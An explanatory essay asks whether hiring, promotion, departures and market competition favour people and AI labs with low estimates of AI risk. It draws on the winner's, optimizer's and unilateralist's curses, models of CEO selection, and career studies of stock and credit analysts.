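# Do AI labs and their market favour people and companies with low risk estimates?

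## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge how dangerous their products might become, and the people who make those judgements disagree widely. A *risk estimate* is how likely a person or organisation thinks a given harm is, in numbers or in words. One hypothesis is that hiring, promotion, departures and competition all favour the people and companies with the lowest risk estimates, so that the people who worry least about AI end up making the decisions about it. This could happen even if everyone is honest and nobody changes their mind, and whether or not the low estimates are wrong.

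### Labs, harms and safety frameworks

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

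Risk estimates concern several kinds of harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, from malfunctions, which include the loss of human control over an AI system, and from systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model escaping its developer's control. Public debate is often about a larger harm, existential catastrophe, and p(doom) is shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes one. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), so two people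 who both say 10% may have different events in mind.

A *safety framework* is a lab's published rules on which dangers it tests for, which results require safeguards, and who decides. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability levels that trigger stronger controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such commitments were voluntary. SB 53, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Risk estimates still matter under these rules, because someone at the lab has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate.

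### Staff, leaders and whole labs

The hypothesis has three versions, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. In the version about staff, worried people apply to frontier labs less often, and labs hire fewer of them, promote them less and lose them sooner. A related idea appeared early on in Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* (2023), where a correspondent, Ben R., argued that a stigma on AI research would discourage "prosocial and thoughtful" people from entering it. He was concerned more with character than with risk estimates, and he used the point to argue against slowing AI down.

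Organisational psychologists have a general theory of this kind, Ben Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model. As *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes it, organisations attract people like those already there, choose similar people from among the applicants, and lose those who don't fit. *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed forty years of research and found 321 studies that based hypotheses on the model, of which 77 tested any part of it. Only one published study directly tested the central prediction, that this cycle makes organisations homogeneous. The model therefore makes selection in AI labs plausible, but it is weak evidence that such selection happens.

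For leaders, the question is who founds and runs a lab. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that some people in 2015 already thought such a system might be very hard to make safe, and add, "None of them founded OpenAI." Founders are people who expected the venture to go well enough to attempt it. This resembles the *winner's curse* in economics, the tendency for whoever wins or acts first to have the most overoptimistic estimate. Raising money may filter the candidates further. A commenter on the essay *Principles for the AGI Race* suggested that anyone able to raise the capital for a frontier lab is unlikely to aspire to principles like those in the essay.

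The founders of AI labs do not all fit this pattern neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Either Altman's estimate was high and he went ahead anyway, or, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect of many such statements, he did not fully believe what he wrote. Neither reading is a simple case of selection for a low estimate.

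The claim about whole labs is that the market favours those with low risk estimates. A lab that sees little danger can spend less on tests and safeguards, release its models sooner and win customers from a more cautious rival. Suppose two labs of equal size put a certain risk at 2% and 18%, an average of 10%. If the first grows to three times the size of the second, the average weighted by size falls to 6%, although neither lab has revised its estimate. Low estimates may prevail even without this growth. When any one of several labs can take a step alone, the lab with the most favourable estimate can go ahead even if the others hold back, so labs take such steps too often, a problem philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*.

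Competition can also make labs less careful without favouring those with low risk estimates. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. If Benton is right, even a worried lab underinvests, and replacing its leaders with more worried ones would change little.

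### Selection and three things that resemble it

*Selection* here means a change in a group's average view because of who joins, rises, stays or survives, without anyone changing their mind. For example, in a lab with 100 staff, fifty might put the risk of some catastrophe at 2%, thirty at 10% and twenty at 30%, which gives a mean of 10%. If ten of the twenty most worried people leave and the lab replaces them with people who put the risk at 2%, the mean falls to 7.2%. The median falls further, from 6% to 2%.

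An outsider could not tell that this had happened just by hearing that the lab's staff had become less worried, or by seeing the lab continue a dangerous project. At least three other histories look much the same from outside. The table follows the same ten people through each of them.

| Explanation | What happens to the ten | Mean of what staff believe | Mean of what staff tell management |
|---|---|---|---|
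| Selection | They leave, and people at 2% replace them | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Motivated reasoning | They stay and come to believe 2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Filtered reporting | They stay, still believe 30% and report 2% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Knowing gamble | They stay, believe 30%, say so, and the project goes ahead | 10% | 10% |

People engage in *motivated reasoning* when they come to believe what it suits them to believe. It differs from selection because it changes people's minds. Yoshua Bengio, whose work in deep learning helped lead to present-day AI, describes doing this himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for a long time he minimised colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing the work he loved. Replacing a lab's staff would not solve this problem if the new staff were soon under the same pressure.

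*Filtered reporting* is a gap between what people believe and what they tell their superiors or the public. Staff at leading AI companies had significant worries about the safety of their work, according to a government-commissioned report covered in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). These worries would count as filtered reporting only if the same people had told their managers something milder. People can also report more worry than they feel. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 some executives called AI a world-ending danger, without really expecting the world to end, because the claim attracted attention and funding.

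In a *knowing gamble*, people go ahead while believing the risk is high, for instance because a rival would otherwise get there first. Elon Musk, who had long warned about AI before starting his own AI company, said in 2025 that "you can either be a spectator or a participant", as Yudkowsky and Soares quote him. Several people at the labs have published high estimates and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem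 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These figures are evidence against the claim that labs keep only people who see no danger, but they do not rule out selection. An estimate of 25% would be high in most industries, but it is low compared with that of someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and would never join a lab. The four explanations can also operate together. For example, if a lab penalises candour, some worried staff may stop speaking up and others may leave.

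### When a low estimate is the right one

An estimate is *low* if it is below other people's, and *optimistic* if it is below what the evidence warrants. In the example above, the departures make the lab's average too optimistic if the true risk is 10%, but bring it closer to the truth if the true risk is 2%.

Nobody can yet say with confidence which case is the real one. In estimates collected by Axios, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives 10% to 20% but says that anybody who produces such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A person might have good reasons for a low estimate. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 judged that the systems of the time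 could not cause humanity to lose control, and people who build such systems may know more than outsiders about their limits. But the disputed estimates mostly concern future systems, and experience with present ones is only a partial guide to those.

Selection can also have innocent causes. Someone who studies the arguments for catastrophe and finds them weak has more reason to take a job at a lab than someone who finds them strong, so labs would fill with people who have low risk estimates even if those estimates were right. Like-mindedness doesn't necessarily harm an organisation either. Van Iddekinge and colleagues report several studies in which more homogeneous organisations performed better, contrary to what Schneider's theory implies. Evidence that labs select for low estimates would therefore be a reason to check those estimates independently, but it would not by itself show that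 they are too low.

### How responsible people could make an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Vojta Kovařík, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the staff-level mechanism. Kovařík imagines a company choosing between two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. With option B, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, so it would choose A. Its employees, being decent people, would prefer B. Kovařík offers several mechanisms by which the company could still end up with A.

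One such practice is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk of option A is 10%, and people's beliefs about it vary randomly. If the company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, every employee will sincerely but mistakenly favour option A. Nobody needs to plan this result, and Kovařík expects most such practices to arise without deliberate effort, since companies that compete over time tend to keep whatever helps their revenue.

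Another is the dismissal of dissenters. Suppose the company needs its staff to go along with option A, but all of them oppose it. If it fires or sidelines whoever objects and finds a replacement who will comply, each objector loses a job without stopping option A. Compliance then looks rational unless the staff can coordinate. Kovařík adds that the policy also hurts the company, through delays and less skilled replacements, and he advises people not to go along with things they oppose.

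Risk estimates can also be too low because information is divided among teams. Perhaps nobody would accept a 10% risk, but recognising it requires three facts, and three teams that seldom talk to one another each know only one. Each team's estimate may then be reasonable given what it knows but still too low.

Only the hiring mechanism is purely selection. Dismissals change who works at a company, but the threat of dismissal also leads those who remain to keep quiet, which is filtered reporting. Divided information lowers risk estimates without removing anyone or giving anyone a motive to believe what is convenient. Kovařík calls his list an "existence proof rather than an accurate picture" of what drives AI companies, and allows that the overall effect inside them could be to encourage responsible behaviour. An OpenAI employee who replied to the post thought selective hiring was "very real"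 and divided information was probably a minor factor.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Selection and motivated reasoning would produce the same spread of beliefs in a lab, as the table shows, so a single survey cannot distinguish them. Economists had the same problem when they asked whether economics courses make students less generous or less generous students choose economics, and some addressed it by tracking the same students over time. The equivalent for a lab would be to ask people confidentially, when they apply and every year afterwards, how likely one defined harm is over one defined period. Comparing their answers with what they tell management would reveal filtered reporting. If the leaders' confidential estimates were high and the lab went ahead anyway, that would suggest a knowing gamble.

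The natural way to look for an effect of promotion is to compare risk estimates by seniority. If labs promote the least worried people, senior staff should have lower estimates than junior staff, and should have had lower estimates than their peers before they were promoted. The second condition matters because power and pay could lower a person's estimate after promotion. If senior staff are more worried than junior staff, that would count against the hypothesis, although senior staff might be early employees who joined when the lab attracted more worried people.

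Comparing the risk estimates of staff who left with those of staff who stayed can test whether more worried people tend to leave. The estimates must date from before the departures, since people often speak more freely once they have left. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, key staff who remained endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Some worried staff therefore stayed, and one resignation cannot show whether leavers are more worried on average.

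For hiring, the test is to compare applicants with the people who get the job. If the two groups match but both are less worried than similar engineers elsewhere, the sorting happens before anyone applies, and a fairer interview would not change it. The choice of comparison group matters because low concern about extinction is also common outside the labs. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey by Responsible AI UK, found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as a worry, with similar shares in academia and industry. A lab might also select for something that correlates with low estimates, such as "culture fit". A participant in the discussion under Kovařík's post accepted this possibility but warned against relying on it, since anyone faced with a negative result could always claim that the real mechanism is more indirect.

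If the market selects for labs with low risk estimates, the labs with the lowest estimates at the start of a period should gain the most revenue, computing power or talent by the end of it, because they spent less on precautions. If labs with high and low estimates grow equally fast and neglect safety equally, Benton's explanation fits better. The order of events matters again, because success could make a lab's leaders more confident that its products are safe. There are also so few frontier labs that one company's fortunes could reverse the result.

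## How can selection produce optimism when nobody is biased?

A group can make over-optimistic decisions even when its members are honest and their estimates are right on average. This happens when the estimates contain some error and the most favourable one counts for more than the rest. For example, the bidder with the most favourable estimate may win an auction, a company may adopt the plan with the most favourable forecast, or the most optimistic actor may take a step that everyone else has declined. A related effect can determine which manager gets promoted.

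### Winning bids and best-looking options

Suppose five oil companies bid for a field that would be worth $100 million to any of them, but none of them knows this and each has to estimate the value. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero, and have a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of $20 million. The highest of the five estimates will then be about $123 million on average. If each company bids its estimate, the winner will usually pay too much, which is known as the winner's curse. The curse gets worse with more bidders, because it becomes likelier that at least one of them has badly overestimated the value (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Winning is itself a sign of having paid too much, because every other bidder thought the field was worth less than the winner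 paid, and those bidders may include everyone else in the world with an interest in it (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

When builders compete for a contract, the lowest bid wins, and the winner has probably underestimated the cost. This case is the closer parallel to risk estimates because a low estimate is favourable there too.

A single decision-maker with several options faces a similar problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The optimizer's curse*. Someone who takes estimates of value at face value and picks the option with the highest should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if all the estimates are unbiased. This is because the highest estimate tends to reflect a large positive error as well as any real merit the option has. In Smith and Winkler's example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options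 each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect a disappointment of 0.85. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment would be about two.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73%. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is only 0.07. The original article had given 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse fades more slowly than it had indicated.

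The statistician Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that choosing the best-looking option can be a perfectly good decision even when the forecast for that option is too optimistic. If a lab compares ten plans for releasing a model and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk, it may well have found the safest plan, but it should expect the plan to be more dangerous than estimated.

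### Five labs that can each act alone

An oil company that overpays mostly hurts itself. Bostrom and colleagues consider steps that affect everybody, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result, when each of several actors could take the step without the others' consent. They assume that all the actors care only about the common good and differ only in their estimates of what the step would do. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

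P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one actor takes the step grows quickly with *N*. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the actors' errors, a single actor would take the step 16% of the time, but at least one of four would do so about 50% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

The same calculation works for risk estimates. Suppose that releasing a powerful model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that any of five labs could release it. Each lab will do so if it puts the risk below 5%. Errors are easier to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no lower limit. A risk of 10% is log-odds of −2.20, and a risk of 5% is −2.94. Suppose also that each lab's error is independent and unbiased in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical lab might put the risk between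 about 4% and 23%.

A lab goes ahead if its error is below −0.75, which happens about 23% of the time. The chance that all five labs hold back is 0.7725⁵, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 72%. The lowest of five such errors averages −1.16, which gives log-odds of −3.36 and a risk estimate of about 3.4%. The least worried lab will therefore typically, and sincerely, estimate the risk at about a third of its true level. With ten labs, the chance of a release rises to 92% and the typical lowest estimate falls to 2.3%.

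The labs' typical estimate remains correct throughout. Pooling estimates even works better in a larger group, since independent errors tend to cancel out, but the most extreme estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. The damage also depends on the true risk. If it were 2%, some lab would almost certainly go ahead, and by the labs' own standard it would be right to do so.

Several assumptions in the example make the effect larger than it is likely to be among real labs, most importantly the assumption that the labs' errors are independent. AI labs read much of the same research and run similar tests, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in each lab's error came from a source common to all five, the chance of a release would be about 53% instead of 72%. If the labs shared the whole error, it would be 23%, the same as for one lab. Shared errors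 reduce the part of the problem that comes from selection, but when the shared error favours release, all five labs go ahead together and none has a dissenting estimate with which to warn the others.

Labs could also correct for the curse. Experienced bidders lower their bids to what the item would be worth if they turned out to be the highest bidder. Similarly, a lab could ask how dangerous the release would look if the other four had examined it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such actors should be when the true value of the step and the errors in their estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Two actors should each require an estimated value above 0.54, and four actors a value above 1, while a lone actor would need only a value above zero. In the five-lab example, lowering every lab's threshold from 5% to about 2.1%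 would bring the chance of a release back down to 23%.

This is harder in practice than in theory. A lab has to know roughly how many others could take the step and how large their errors are, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can carry out the full calculation. Part of the gain is also lost if even one lab keeps the higher threshold. If four labs adopt the lower threshold and the fifth keeps to 5%, the chance of a release is 37%.

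Changing who decides can remove the bias without anyone revising their estimate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide. The table shows the chance of a release in the five-lab example under four rules. With a threshold of 5%, the labs should hold back if the true risk is 10% and go ahead if it is 2%.

| Who decides | Chance of release if the true risk is 10% | Chance of release if the true risk is 2% |
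|---|---|---|
| Any lab can act alone | 72% | over 99.9% |
| One lab, named in advance | 23% | 83% |
| A majority of the five | 8% | 96% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 39% |

Giving the most cautious lab a veto almost eliminates the dangerous release, but it also blocks the acceptable one 61% of the time. The outcome then depends on the highest risk estimate, which is just as likely to contain a large error as the lowest one was. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example. A majority vote does well on both releases because its outcome depends on the middle estimate.

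Earlier selection can skew even a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors may be unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out skews the vote towards those who liked the idea. A vote among frontier labs would be skewed in this way if people who thought the technology too dangerous had decided against founding one.

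Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this objection. In reply to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that successful mavericks may be better remembered than unsuccessful ones, and that past societies often put strong pressure on people to conform, which the curse helped to offset. On that view, the curse does most damage where little else holds people back. Frontier labs may be such a case if Benton is right that competition already pushes them to spend too little on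 safety.

The model leaves out this competition and assumes that it doesn't matter who takes the step. A lab that believes it would handle a dangerous AI system more safely than its rivals has a reason to go first that the model omits.

### Choosing a plan because one overrates it

People can also become optimistic about their own plans by choosing among them. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers people who reason correctly but start from different priors (beliefs held before seeing any evidence). Each person picks the action they think is most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

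The derivation is short. Let a person give *n* actions the probabilities of success p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, and suppose that people's beliefs about each action vary independently around the same average, *m*. The person chooses the action with the highest probability. Since the highest of several varying numbers is on average above the mean of any one of them,

E[max(p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ)] > m

Someone who didn't choose the action will, on average, put its chance of success at only *m*. So people are more hopeful about their own choices than others are, and if *m* is also the true chance of success, they are too hopeful.

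For example, suppose two actions each succeed half the time. Each person puts each action's chance of success at either 40% or 60%, with equal likelihood, so the estimates are right on average. One person in four gives both actions 40%. The other three choose an action they put at 60%, so people on average expect a 55% chance of success. With three actions to choose from, the average rises to 57.5%. If estimates are instead either 30% or 70%, it is 60% even with two actions. Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, describe it as a general result of Van den Steen's model that optimism grows with the number of projects and with the spread of beliefs. They add that everyone in the model thinks the others overestimate their own chances.

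If labs are like the people in the model, each would sincerely consider its own approach to safety the most promising and its rivals' approaches overrated. An outsider who averaged their opinions would conclude that each lab was too optimistic about itself. Asking the labs which of them is the most careful would therefore tell us little.

A choice among plans is selection in the sense used so far only when it affects who joins or leaves a group, as it does when the plan is a career. People who overestimate an AI lab's chances of going well are more likely to found or join one, so those at the lab will on average be too optimistic from the day they arrive.

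Evidence that everybody accepts would weaken the effect by bringing people's beliefs closer together. It is harder to correct for the effect here than in an auction, where bidders know their estimates are noisy and can discount them. The people in Van den Steen's model regard their own starting beliefs as correct, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

### Promotion for people who underestimate risk

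Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, model how a rational board that wants only to maximise the firm's value chooses a chief executive. The board is unbiased, but some managers are overconfident and underestimate the risk of their projects. The board cannot observe managers' ability directly, so it infers ability from results and promotes the manager with the best ones. All the managers dislike risk, but overconfident managers see less of it and so take on riskier projects, whose results are more often very good or very bad. Very good results therefore come disproportionately from people who took large risks. Goel and Thakor conclude that an overconfident manager is more likely than a rational one to be promoted, despite sometimes making investments that destroy value.

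A simpler example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten managers each run a project for a year. Five choose safe projects that earn 5 for certain. The other five choose risky projects, each with an independent 80% chance of earning 10 and a 20% chance of losing 50. A risky project loses 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2), so the firm would be better off if nobody chose one. Yet a manager with a safe project comes first only if all five risky projects fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. In the other 99.97% of cases, the top performer is a manager who chose a risky project.

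The board in this example can promote the wrong manager because it sees earnings but not risks. If it knew which projects were risky, it would promote one of the cautious managers. The result also depends on the risky projects failing independently. If all five could only fail together, in a common shock such as a recession, the top performer would be a risk-taker in only 80% of cases.

Moderate overconfidence can also benefit the firm in Goel and Thakor's model. A chief executive who dislikes risk will turn down some projects that the shareholders would want, and moderate overconfidence offsets this reluctance. A very overconfident executive accepts projects that destroy value and does too little to investigate them beforehand. The board therefore keeps moderately overconfident executives and dismisses those who are excessively diffident or excessively overconfident.

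The model does not show that real boards behave like this. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that overconfident executives were more likely to become CEO where boards were busy or entrenched, and suggested that such boards may mistake luck for skill. The model also concerns financial risk, and a manager who is relaxed about losing money may not be relaxed about catastrophe. The argument applies to AI labs to the extent that taking less care over safety produces visible successes, such as earlier releases, while the added danger is not visible.

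### Rare catastrophes and missing feedback

Waiting longer before promoting anyone would reduce the problem in the promotion example. If the board adds up each manager's earnings over five years, the top performer is a risk-taker in 86% of cases. Over ten years the figure drops to 43%, because a risk-taker can then beat a safe manager's total only by never having lost. Quick, frequent feedback exposes both bad gambles and bad forecasts, and it allows statistical correction. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method for removing the winner's curse from estimates at Meta Platforms and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. They designed it for settings that produce many results, and few people forecasting catastrophes have many results to work with.

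If the risky project instead fails only once in a hundred years on average but then loses 1,190, it is still worth −2 a year. After ten years, there is a 60% chance that none of the five risk-takers has lost anything, in which case each has earned 100 and each cautious manager 50. The top performer is almost certain to be a risk-taker. A board that waited ten years would learn hardly more than one that waited a single year, but a decade of results would seem to support its choice.

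The same difficulty affects risk estimates. Suppose one person thinks that a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and another puts the chance at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% if the first figure is right and 99% if the second is. After ten such years, an impartial observer who initially thought both figures equally likely should favour the lower one by odds of only about 1.09 to 1. The evidence is nearly neutral, though people who had staked their careers on the lower figure might well feel vindicated. A catastrophe would settle the argument too late to be of use, and nobody could learn from one that killed everyone.

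Harm can also build up slowly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting and expected them to do little damage. They spread widely and ruined crops. His estimate would have looked reasonable for some time, and by the time it was plainly wrong, nobody could remove the rabbits. Bostrom and colleagues use the story as an example of the unilateralist's curse, since many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not.

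Even when results arrive, they may come from a skewed sample. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who judge a new project by the results of similar projects, but who can see only the projects that somebody carried out. Projects that looked bad to everyone who examined them produced no returns to observe, so the visible returns make the new project look better than it is, and the investors invest too much. Careful investors make this worse for the others, because they carry out only the projects that deserve it and so improve the record that everyone else relies on. A similar problem could arise with AI models. If labs hold back the models that look most dangerous, the safety record of released models is a poor guide to what would happen if a less careful lab released everything.

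People may also draw the wrong lesson from feedback. In Van den Steen's model, someone who has overestimated an action's chances will tend to blame outside causes if it fails and credit their own good choice if it succeeds. More data does not necessarily help. Van den Steen later showed, in *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* (2010), that people who update their beliefs rationally give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, and that their overconfidence in the final estimate tends to grow as the data accumulate.

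Minor accidents and near misses could supply some of the missing feedback, because they happen more often than catastrophes and people survive them. How much people can learn from them depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones, and on whether those who notice them can get others to listen.

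## Do organisations reward people who give favourable forecasts?

In Goel and Thakor's model, even a careful board promotes overconfident managers, but we can't tell from a model whether real employers favour optimists. To find out, researchers need data on what people forecast, what then happened and how the forecasters' careers went. Finance is a good place to look because analysts publish dated forecasts under their own names, and the results are often known within a year or two.

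### Stock analysts

Stock analysts work for brokerages and forecast the earnings of the companies they cover. Fund managers who use a brokerage's research want accurate forecasts, but favourable ones persuade people to buy shares, which earns the brokerage commissions and helps it win investment-banking business. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000 to see how accuracy and optimism affected their careers.

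Hong and Kubik did not know what the analysts earned, so they tracked moves between high-status and low-status brokerages. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls fund managers on the best analysts in each industry. Hong and Kubik classed the ten or so brokerages that employed the most winners as high-status. These brokerages had about 23% of all analysts and paid much better than the rest.

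They measured optimism by counting how often, over three years, an analyst's forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts for the same company. They used other analysts as the benchmark because the whole profession tended to forecast too high, so even the most cautious analyst's forecast might have proved too high. They measured accuracy by ranking the analysts covering each company by the size of their errors.

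Hong and Kubik found that the least accurate tenth of analysts were 62% more likely than others to move down to a low-status brokerage and 52% less likely to move up to a high-status one. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. An experienced analyst at a low-status brokerage had on average a 2.7% chance of moving up each year, compared with about 5.2% for the most optimistic. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about 41% of the most optimistic analysts would move up at least once, compared with 24% of analysts in general.

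The most pessimistic tenth did slightly worse than average, but the difference could be due to chance. Hong and Kubik suggest that an analyst who stands out above the consensus brings in buyers, while being very negative rather than somewhat negative hardly affects sales. They also note that writing a convincing optimistic report may take some skill, so brokerages may partly have been rewarding that skill.

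Optimism helped analysts more when their employer had more to gain from it. Some brokerages also underwrite shares, meaning they manage a company's first sale of shares to the public and want the price to be high. For analysts who covered no companies that their employer had underwritten, being among the most optimistic tenth lowered the yearly chance of moving down by 1.7 percentage points. If the employer had underwritten 5% of the companies an analyst covered, optimism lowered that chance by about another three points. The penalty for being among the least accurate also shrank, from about six points to four. The statistical evidence for both changes is fairly weak.

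The late-1990s boom in technology shares had a similar effect. Before 1996, being among the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points, but from 1996 to 2000 it raised it by only 4.6. Optimism lowered the chance of moving down by about two points before the boom and four during it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hong and Kubik retell a story from the financial press about Merrill Lynch, which lost an analyst, Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and would not go along with the figures that technology companies gave him. It then hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to go along with them. Merrill Lynch assigned Blodget to cover Microsoft, a highly coveted job, even after the shares he had championed collapsed.

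These results concern what analysts published, which may differ from what they believed. A brokerage that hires people with favourable forecasts will get some sincere optimists and some people who have learned to sound optimistic. Only the sincere optimists make the average belief at the brokerage more optimistic, but an outsider reading its research would see the same optimism from both groups.

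### Credit analysts

Credit rating agencies grade how likely companies are to repay their debts, and the companies usually pay for their own ratings. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, studied 177 analysts at one agency, Moody's, from 2002 to 2011. They collected names and job titles from more than 40,000 reports and inferred 102 promotions from changes of title. They used LinkedIn to find where analysts went after their names stopped appearing. They counted 45 departures that probably reflected badly on the analyst, leaving out analysts who had moved within Moody's or to a more prestigious employer.

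Kisgen and colleagues considered analysts accurate if their ratings moved share prices unusually far, or if the rival agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) later changed its rating towards theirs. They considered analysts pessimistic if they often downgraded companies that S&P did not, or if their ratings were mostly lower than a statistical model predicted from the companies' finances.

An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy raised the odds of a good career outcome by about 60%, while the same increase in pessimism cut them by about 30%. Optimism had no reliable effect. Moody's promoted 14.6% of analysts who had shown neither of the two signs of pessimism the year before, and 6.1% of those who had shown both.

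Analysts with a good record could be somewhat pessimistic and still be promoted. Moody's promoted 36% of those who had the highest accuracy score and showed one sign of pessimism, and none of them left. Among those with the lowest accuracy score and both signs of pessimism, it promoted nobody and a third left. Some of these groups must be small, since there were only 102 promotions in all, but the pattern is evidence that Moody's did not simply get rid of all pessimistic analysts.

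Moody's was less tolerant of bad news that surprised investors. If an analyst's report caused the rated company's share price to fall by about 10% or more, the analyst's odds of a good outcome the next year were between 36% and 53% lower. A fall that large suggests that the report gave investors new information, which is the purpose of a rating. Moody's was also about 50% more likely to assign a new analyst to a company if it had downgraded the company the year before and S&P had not. Kisgen and colleagues found no evidence that the new analysts gave more favourable ratings, so the original downgrades may well have been justified.

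Accuracy appears to have counted for less in careers at Moody's after the US Securities and Exchange Commission began annual audits of the rating agencies in September 2007. The audits checked whether the agencies followed their own published methods, not whether their ratings were accurate. Kisgen and colleagues call the evidence for this change only suggestive, and the financial crisis came at about the same time, so the audits may not have caused it.

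The brokerages rewarded optimism without clearly punishing pessimism, while Moody's punished pessimism without clearly rewarding optimism. This difference makes sense because an unusually favourable forecast helps a brokerage sell shares, whereas a company that pays Moody's for its rating has most reason to complain when Moody's downgrades it and S&P does not.

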